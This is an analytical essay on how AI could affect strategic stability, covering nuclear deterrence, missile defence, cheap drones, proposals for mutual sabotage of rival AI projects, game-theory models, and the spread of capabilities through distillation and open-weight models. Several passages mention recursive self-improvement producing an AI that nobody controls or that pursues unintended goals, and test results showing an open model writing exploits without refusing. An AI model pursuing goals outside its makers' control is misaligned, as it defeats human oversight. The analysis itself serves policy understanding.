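Hackers cannot reach other parts of the network. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership appeared to be dead.

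Hackers cannot test their malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. They have to practise on a copy, which is only as accurate as their knowledge of a highly secret system. Some defences against hacking are also dangerous. In the wargames on nuclear command, teams that feared hacking were more willing to let commanders fire without further orders.

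### Stopping the missiles

A national missile defence would have to detect a launch, follow perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them all in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

AI could predict the paths of incoming missiles, help tell warheads from decoys and help design lighter interceptors. To learn to recognise decoys, it would need good data on them, which rivals have good reason to hide or falsify during their missile tests. A decoy is also often much cheaper than an interceptor, so an attacker can afford to add more decoys.

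Missiles that change course in flight are harder to intercept, and some nuclear weapons do not need missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that states facing a near-perfect defence might hide small nuclear devices inside the enemy's country in advance. Building a new defence would also take years, and rivals would see it happening and have time to respond.

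### How much success would be enough

An attacker might combine several imperfect methods. Suppose a first strike destroys 95 per cent of the victim's 300 missiles, and missile defences stop 80 per cent of the rest. Three missiles would get through. A first strike could therefore tempt a state even if every method it relies on is imperfect.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a strike has failed if even a few weapons survive to hit the attacker's cities. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make nuclear threats more credible well before it made a perfect strike possible. How much damage a country will accept is a political judgement, and leaders may not know the answer until a crisis.

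Leaders would also have to believe the estimate. Nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire arsenal, so a president would have to act on the results of a simulation. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would accept this without question. A president probably would not, since a mistake would mean losing several cities.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is much more worried and thinks a large lead in AI could overturn the nuclear balance. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to disable almost all of a rival's missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines.

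The disagreement is largely about whether new methods of attack would arrive faster than countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that weapons have so far improved slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate. It describes a hypothetical in which the United States fielded intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. It suggests that automated military research could open a similar gap.

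Winter-Levy accepts that very rapid progress could create such a window, but expects testing, planning and politics to keep slowing armed forces down. This is the stronger position for anything that needs new ships, sensors or interceptors, but it is weaker for software that makes better use of existing sensors.

### Why a feared breakthrough can be dangerous

In the model of preventive war, leaders act on what they believe about the future, so they may attack because of a weapon that will never work. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

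Cai lists "psychological anxiety" among the ways AI can affect stability. Governments fear that rivals will overtake them, write the rules for AI without them and reduce their standing as great powers. They may then panic without asking whether the new technology works. Cai's essay predates today's models, but the Russian reaction to missile defence illustrates the problem.

In 2002, the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. It has never had a defence that could stop a full Russian attack, but Fearon reports that Russian worry that it might one day build one appears to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear torpedo that the United States now has to worry about.

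Even sensible precautions can make an accident more likely. A government that thinks its missiles are vulnerable may build more warheads, drive its launchers faster, or give junior officers authority to fire. It may also send fewer radio messages that an enemy could intercept, which makes its forces harder to control. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive in most cases, but they think the arms race needed to preserve it could be costly and frightening.

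Secrecy makes these fears harder to correct. A state that has learned to track its rival's launchers will want to hide this, because the rival could respond with netting and decoys. But a state that has not learned to do so cannot easily prove that it hasn't, because outsiders cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. The mathematical and cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 came from internal models, so foreign governments also know that a laboratory's public products may not show what it can do.

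Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer, but Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that racing encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's case for transparency is more convincing than her case for speed, since a fast race could remain secret and would leave rivals less time to adapt. Governments are also especially reluctant to disclose military uses of AI.

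Cai notes that better surveillance can sometimes give a state less reason to fear an attack, because the state can see that its opponent is not preparing one. In a crisis, though, the same surveillance may look to the opponent like a search for targets.

An abrupt advantage is more dangerous than a gradual one, as in the model of preventive war. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI, according to an SLDinfo publication of the same name (2026).

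But a lead in AI may not last long enough to be decisive. Cai notes that industrial Britain was decades or more ahead of agricultural China when the First Opium War began in 1839, but expects countries to catch up within a year or two in the age of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that present security cannot prevent foreign governments from stealing advanced models. Theft could quickly erase an advantage that lay only in software, though it would not give the thief any submarines or factories. Leaders who expected this would have less reason to panic about a rival's breakthrough.

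### Cheap drones and systems that need an industry

Armed groups cannot build a network of sensors across the Pacific, so most of the research that threatens nuclear retaliation is useless to them. They gain more from AI that improves weapons they can already buy or assemble. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post, distinguishes weapons that mainly require expertise from those that mainly require materials and industry. AI can replace an expert, but a nuclear bomb still needs enriched material, which takes a large and costly plant to produce. Fearon's suggestion that AGI might begin to spread access to nuclear weapons is therefore more worrying if the weapons would go to small states than if they would go to terrorists, who are less able to build such a plant.

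Drones are much easier to obtain. Many use ordinary commercial parts, and software that guides one drone can guide thousands more at almost no extra cost. AI could let a drone keep flying towards its target after jamming cuts off its pilot, and it reduces the training users need.

Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI are allowing smaller states and non-state actors to do damage out of proportion to their size. The United States long had a major lead in stealth aircraft and precision weapons, but Scharre does not expect it to have a similar lead in drones and AI. Scharre describes the war with Iran as the United States' first experience of this change.

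Drones can also exhaust a richer defender. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones that cost $20,000 each, and the defender shoots down 80 of them with interceptors that cost $500,000 each. The attacker spends $2 million and the defender $40 million, and 20 drones still get through. *AI and Cheap Weapons* claims that drones disabled a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week even though only 20 per cent of them survived. However, a state's factories supplied that campaign, and an armed group would struggle to sustain such attacks.

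| Result of research | What it needs besides a design | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for a few cheap drones | Commercial parts, explosives and some practice | Armed groups and almost any state |
| A large drone force | Factories, spare parts and trained units | Many states, and a few well-supplied armed groups |
| Faster analysis of secret intelligence | Satellites, intercepted signals and skilled analysts | Mainly major powers |
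| Tracking submarines across an ocean | Huge numbers of sensors, ships and underwater vehicles | At most a few major powers |
| National missile defence | Radars, satellites, interceptors and decades of spending | Only the richest states |

Small states have already used drones effectively. Fearon credits drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helping Ukraine hold back Russian advances. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields, damaging and destroying bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia could still have retaliated with its submarines and land-based missiles.

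Fearon expects AI to favour defenders in most conventional wars, because attackers have to cross open ground where drones can find them. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that even if an AGI found the route through prepared defences that minimised losses, the attacker's losses would still be heavy. This would help a small country with a large, hostile neighbour, but it offers little protection against a terrorist group, which does not need to hold ground and may only want to hit one building.

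## Attacking a rival's AI development before it succeeds

A government that fears a rival's future weapons may try to stop the AI project that would help design them. It could hack the project or bomb the data centres where the project trains and runs its models. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, would use the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. That threat might make governments more careful. But it is a poor basis for a lasting peace, because rivals would struggle to tell when an attack was justified, and an attack might only delay the result the attacker feared.

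Supporters of MAIM often call this kind of sabotage "preemptive", but most of it would be preventive.

### The case for mutual sabotage

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument for a case in which the United States leads China in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). If the United States built ASI alone, China would lose the power to protect itself. China would therefore sabotage the American project, and the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war.

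Supporters therefore predict that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. They also recommend making this standoff more likely and more stable, so that both countries advance slowly together. *Superintelligence Strategy* defends both positions, but a reader could accept the prediction and still think the standoff too dangerous to encourage.

China's fear of sudden defeat makes sense only if a small lead can quickly become a large one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect this to happen through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

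Recursive self-improvement could also produce an AI that nobody controls. That risk gives even the leading country's allies a reason to want its project stopped, and so a motive for sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the means to attack a rival's AI development already exist. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Preparing attacks on a rival's computers is already military hackers' job, so they need no special reason to do it.

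Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible actions as a ladder, from secret and limited to open and severe.

| Step | What the state does | What it hopes to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Watches the rival's chips, data centres and scientists | Learn whether the project is dangerous |
| Covert disruption | Secretly degrades the training of new models | Slow the project without a public confrontation |
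| Open cyber attack | Disables computers and lets the rival know why | Show that it is willing to go further |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroys the buildings and the chips inside | Stop a project that survived the milder attacks |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI | Make the project cost more than it is worth |

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis gives two reasons to escalate gradually. The rival gets a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker finds out whether a mild attack is enough.

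The proposal includes several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate. They would develop ways to check where advanced chips are and to inspect data centres, perhaps with the help of AI. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but that more stable versions need verification and enforcement.

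MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The comparison is partly misleading, because under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack, including clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

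### Seeing how close a rival is

A state has to recognise a dangerous AI project before it can stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways this could fail. American spies might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new design for AI models, and China would reach superintelligence unopposed.

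Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of a rival's AI programme to count, but they don't fully show its progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had developed for much less than American companies were spending, partly through better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report, and that at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, are developing advanced models.

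Unreleased models make the problem worse. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than their public ones. A foreign government that had heard about these models could not test them, so it might overestimate American progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept inspections, which could prevent a mistaken attack. Abecassis finds this circular, because to get inspections a state would have to threaten an attack over progress it could not see without them. The state could threaten some other target until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states usually resist.

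Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rivals would be guessing anyway. But under MAIM a wrong guess can lead to an attack, and leaders may act on weaker evidence when the stakes are higher. Suppose attacking would do a state 1 unit of harm and would certainly work, while failing to stop a real bid for dominance would do it 10 units of harm. Attacking is then the better choice whenever leaders put the chance of a real bid above one in ten. A government that attacked every time it put the chance just above that level would be wrong almost nine times out of ten. If failure would do 100 units of harm, a chance of just over one in a hundred would be enough to justify attacking.

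Each government may also worry about what the other suspects. If American leaders thought that China was about to attack because it believed superintelligence was near, they might strike first, even if China's belief was wrong. That attack would be preemptive in the strict sense, and fear of sabotage would have caused it.

Spying may not be a good way to reduce this uncertainty, because a spy who can measure a project's progress can often steal from it too. Arnold warns that governments might hide their work more carefully in response, or spread false reports that they are further behind than they are.

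### Choosing a red line

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a trigger because the term is too vague, and propose intelligence recursion instead. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human help.

A country can approach this line gradually. AI researchers already use AI in their work. If AI's share of that work rose from 60 per cent to 70, then 80, then 90, no single increase would look like a reason to risk a war. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Abecassis thinks it would weaken MAIM, as do Wildeford and Delaney.

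A line drawn at recursion may also come too late. Abecassis considers it plausible that recursion could produce superintelligence before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, which would leave time to act. They add that if recursion proved too fast, inspections could help states agree on an earlier limit.

Any earlier limit on what AI can do would be hard to keep to, because AI abilities are hard to separate. A company that trains a model to write ordinary software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, and they can improve it a good deal after its main training. A government could therefore promise in good faith to stay below a limit and discover later that one of its companies had crossed it.

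Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws restrain people even though they use vague words such as "reasonable". If all else failed, a state could use a small act of sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far.

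The power grid is a weak comparison, because both governments would know if a cyber attack had blacked out the country. With automated research, even the company doing it might be unsure when it had crossed the line. No court could settle whether China had been right to destroy an American data centre, as courts can when a dispute turns on what "reasonable" means.

Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to watch than the share of research that AI does. Such a limit would delay useful AI, and DeepSeek's success with fewer resources suggests that a limit on computing power would need regular tightening. The earlier line is still better, because governments could check it at least imperfectly and may not be able to check AI's share of research at all.

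### Sabotage that only buys time

An attack on an AI project may do less lasting damage than an attack on a weapons factory. Developers monitor a model closely during training, and if somebody interferes, the developers can resume from an earlier saved copy. Malware that damages the chips themselves would have to reach many kinds of hardware before anyone switched off the power. Even Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's uranium enrichment program, damaged only a minority of the country's centrifuges.

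In two tabletop exercises about the AI race that Abecassis watched, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development completely. A few exercises are weak evidence about real governments, but they show that sabotage could plausibly become routine while the race continues, an outcome MAIM's supporters tend to neglect.

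Bombing would do more damage, but the attacker would have to hit many targets. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The victim could also concentrate its surviving chips in one company. Suppose five American companies each have a fifth of the country's AI chips. If Chinese strikes destroyed 60 per cent of the chips and the government gave the rest to one company, that company would have twice as many as before. Most customers would lose their AI services, but the most advanced project might continue.

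Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. They want it to hold back dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a safer arrangement. The threat of attack would force the rival to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. And if the rival continued despite warnings and minor attacks, other states would know it was an aggressor.

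The delay caused by attacking a rival's AI development helps only if governments use it to agree on a limit. If they rebuild without one, the same danger returns, and they trust each other less.

The threat of attack may not deter a rival. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that obeys the threat ends up in much the same position as one that is attacked, because both lose their AI programmes, so a state might as well carry on and risk the attack.

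Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping its project. Trying to build it is then worth 20 on average before losses, while giving up is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if it would lose more than 20 by trying, counting wasted investment, protection and any damage from the attacks. If leaders value superintelligence at 1,000, because they expect a rival to subjugate them if they don't have it, those losses would have to exceed 200.

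Leaders who dislike gambling might give up sooner than this calculation implies, which Abecassis counts in MAIM's favour. But frightened leaders may gamble more. To deter them, the other side would have to threaten much more than the AI project, perhaps the wider economy. MAIM would then shift from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

### Retaliation and escalation

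The victim of sabotage may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. Chinese leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would not believe China's threats to sabotage American AI development.

Current norms also discourage sabotage. Governments treat training an AI model as ordinary business, and they would treat a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand what superintelligence would mean. They regard a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and sabotage as self-defence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr instead call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

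Attitudes may change as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but China and the United States would have to change their minds at about the same time. If China came to see a certain kind of AI research as aggression while Americans still saw it as business, Americans would regard a Chinese attack as unprovoked war, even if China considered it self-defence.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot identify the saboteur. This is true if the aim is only to slow the project down, but anonymous sabotage does not work as a warning, because engineers who find an unexplained fault do not know which government objects to the project or what it wants. A state that wants to send a warning has to reveal itself, which invites retaliation.

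Mazarr warns that the threat of sabotage could also make the leading state hurry through the last and most dangerous stage of the race, when Hendrycks and Khoja most want it to slow down. If it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it might be able to block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja do not deny that a race could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they argue that the same fears would lead to worse attacks without discussions, inspections and a gradual escalation ladder.

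A state that is falling behind can also steal the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A reply published under their essay counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft leaves the victim's project running, so it is less likely than an attack to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Better security at AI companies could therefore remove one of the less violent options.

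### What Root's game assumes

In a study for RAND, Root uses game theory to show how two governments might sabotage each other even though both would be better off if neither did. The study begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the United States and China each choose whether to cooperate or sabotage. The invented numbers below reproduce that situation. Each cell lists the value to the United States first and the value to China second.

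| | China leaves the American project alone | China sabotages the American project |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States leaves China's project alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages China's project** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

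Several assumptions produce this result:

- Weakening a rival that holds back is worth more than the growth both would enjoy in peace, even after the risk of retaliation.
- A state that does nothing while its rival sabotages it does worst of all.
- The two governments choose once, at the same time, and cannot make an enforceable agreement.

Root finds that repeated play makes competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Economists usually expect repeated play to help cooperation, because a state that cheats can expect punishment later. With these numbers, a state that breaks a truce gains 1 immediately and then loses 2 in every later round, so the truce can last if each state values the next round at more than a third of the present one. A race to AGI might differ from an ordinary repeated game because the winner of one round could gain so much power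 that the loser could not retaliate in the next.

Root's last model adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other groups, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. These dangers could give the two governments a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. Suppose, for example, that they lower each country's payoff by a further 2 unless both countries show restraint.

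| | China leaves the American project alone | China sabotages the American project |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States leaves China's project alone** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **The United States sabotages China's project** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back, since 3 is more than 2, but it still does better by attacking if China attacks. Each government therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back.

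*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, not a Prisoner's Dilemma, in choosing whether to race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first, two assumptions that people often use to justify a race. On those assumptions, they argue, a race also makes a war between great powers and a loss of control over AI more likely, so a state that wants to survive has reason not to start a race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country.

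These models assume different payoffs, which nobody can measure. In the first table, China would gain by attacking even if it believed an American promise to hold back, so the promise would not protect the United States. In the second, a credible promise could be enough to protect it. Inspections and talks are therefore most useful if leaders on both sides already believe that an unrestrained race endangers their own country.

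### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios using a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war. They found that war is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

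On Burdette and Demelash's account, the leader may be more likely to attack than the follower, since even a short delay to its rival's project might let it move further ahead. This is awkward for MAIM, which concentrates on a follower that tries to stop the leader. If the leader is the more likely attacker, the follower would have a strong reason to hide its progress in the last months before it caught up, when MAIM's supporters would most want it to accept inspections.

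The danger of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, asks whether the AI race makes war more likely and answers, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It also describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how much AI could change the world may make an attack more likely, but saying little means hoping that powerful machines will somehow create stability when they arrive.

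American and Chinese leaders now discuss AI at their summits, so saying little about it is hardly possible. Advisers can still explain how uncertain any military advantage from AI would be, which would weaken the case for attack without hiding anything. Mazarr finds little sign so far that either government expects sudden defeat. American officials think the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

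### Data centres as targets in 2026

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The strikes show that private ownership will not keep a data centre out of a war. They were not a preventive attack on a rival's AGI project, because Iran was already fighting the United States and Amazon rents computing power to many kinds of business. They are weaker evidence about strikes between the United States and China, whose data centres are much further apart and are in the territory of nuclear powers.

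Five months later the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report that discusses such strikes. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote it. The report examines the choices the United States and China would face in four situations: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, or both have it.

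Stokes's report recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends a diplomatic channel with China, with AGI on the agenda. Press accounts made the report sound like a call to attack. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presents the words of its title as Stokes's own advice. Wilkins's (2026) headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is more accurate.

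Bombing is nevertheless one of the options Stokes discusses. Wilkins quotes the statement that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes acknowledges that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. A country that had fallen behind could instead send saboteurs or hackers. Stokes suggests that cyber attacks on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. That may be right for a small disruption, but it is much less certain for an attack that destroys a project on which the other country believes its future depends.

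At an online event, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This is sensible, because officials who have agreed on a standard of evidence beforehand are less likely to act on a rumour in a crisis. But public discussion of strikes may encourage China to hide or protect its data centres, which would make that evidence harder to get.

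Wilkins ridicules the idea of bombing the competition and notes that scientists have not settled whether AGI is possible. That doubt is not a good reason to avoid planning, because governments routinely plan for events that may never happen. A better argument against strikes is Stokes's finding, in the CNAS report itself, that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the other. It would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. If the United States could live with a Chinese AGI, it would be foolish to risk a nuclear war to prevent one.

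Stokes also doubts that China is making an all-out effort. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the main goal for AI researchers in China, unlike those in Silicon Valley, and may never be. An American attack could change that by convincing Chinese leaders that AGI was worth fighting for. If China did get AGI first, the report recommends that the United States be ready to steal the technology or work out how to copy it. That plan would work only if the Chinese project survived, so it conflicts with any plan to destroy the project.

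### Resilience and restraint

Two groups of proposals are meant to make sabotage unnecessary, one by preparing countries to withstand a rival's attacks and advances, and the other by giving rivals less to fear.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take the first approach. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little, and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them. They model this on the changes that stabilised nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would aim to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

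Mazarr's related proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is more detailed. Companies and the government would disperse and conceal parts of the AI industry, defend them, and keep spare capacity. The United States would also improve its cyber security and its ability to keep essential services running during an attack. Better intelligence would reduce the chance of a surprise, and continued investment would keep the country from falling far behind.

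This conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and warn that a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic. Each side's case depends on how superintelligence arrives. If it came suddenly and brought decisive power, a Chinese government that could no longer sabotage American data centres might see war as its only option. If it came gradually, protected data centres would remove the temptation to attack, and China would still have time to catch up.

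Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps at different times in different fields, and expects people to need years to turn discoveries into products. This is persuasive for weapons, which somebody still has to build and test, but less so for software. The mathematical results of late 2026 came from unreleased models, and a leap in hacking ability could likewise happen before foreign governments knew about it.

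Resilience measures also look the same from outside whatever their purpose. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive strategy in which the United States would protect its AI projects, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, keeping open the possibility of a decisive American victory. China could not tell from satellite images whether a data centre had been fortified as part of that strategy or only to help a country survive the race.

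Promises of restraint could help, but the leader and the follower would have to promise different things. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI development. This would reassure the leader, but the follower would still fear what the leader might do with its power. The leader's promise in Patell and Guest's game is meant to reduce that fear.

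That promise is credible only if the penalty for breaking it at least matches the gain from dominance, and resilience can reduce that gain. For example, a penalty of 40 is too small if dominance over a defenceless rival is worth 100, but just enough if the rival's defences reduce the gain to 40. But the rival would have to build those defences before the leader pulled ahead, because it might not have time if it waited for proof of danger.

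## How state and non-state threats feed each other

A government can lose control of what its data centres produce even if it protects them from sabotage. A hacking tool that a state builds for use against a rival may reach criminals, whose actions may in turn bring two governments into conflict. Qi Haotian writes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, that the state and non-state domains "are not insulated from one another", because models, researchers and software all cross borders.

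### How capabilities spread

A company can copy much of what a competitor's model does without breaking into the competitor's computers. It asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Guarding a data centre does little to prevent distillation, because the copier can pose as an ordinary customer.

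The accusation comes from a rival government and does not show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying, but the commercial motive is clear. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). DeepSeek and Z.ai both release open-weight models, so capabilities they copy for profit can become available to everyone.

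Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about four to ten months. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Their results appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks many models over time, and a LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, combines results from 17 tests.

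| Source | What it measured | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
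| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Open models do better on public test questions than on unpublished ones, perhaps because some developers have trained on the public ones. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure shows no sign of further narrowing.

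A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In one of CAISI's tests, models had to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent of the possible goals, while Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, achieved 57 per cent. GLM-5.2, an open model, was probably the best available to someone who didn't want a company monitoring their use, but it was much weaker than the best model in existence.

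Defenders who can use the best closed models have those months to find and repair flaws, but that may not be long enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2's safeguards were incomplete to begin with. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to develop an attack when the user stated no harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

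Intelligence agencies can also lose control of their hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2017 the WannaCry malware used one of them to spread, locking computers in British hospitals and many other places, and NotPetya used the same tool a month later. Each program was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt to its surroundings. Together they still did more than $14 billion of damage, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025).

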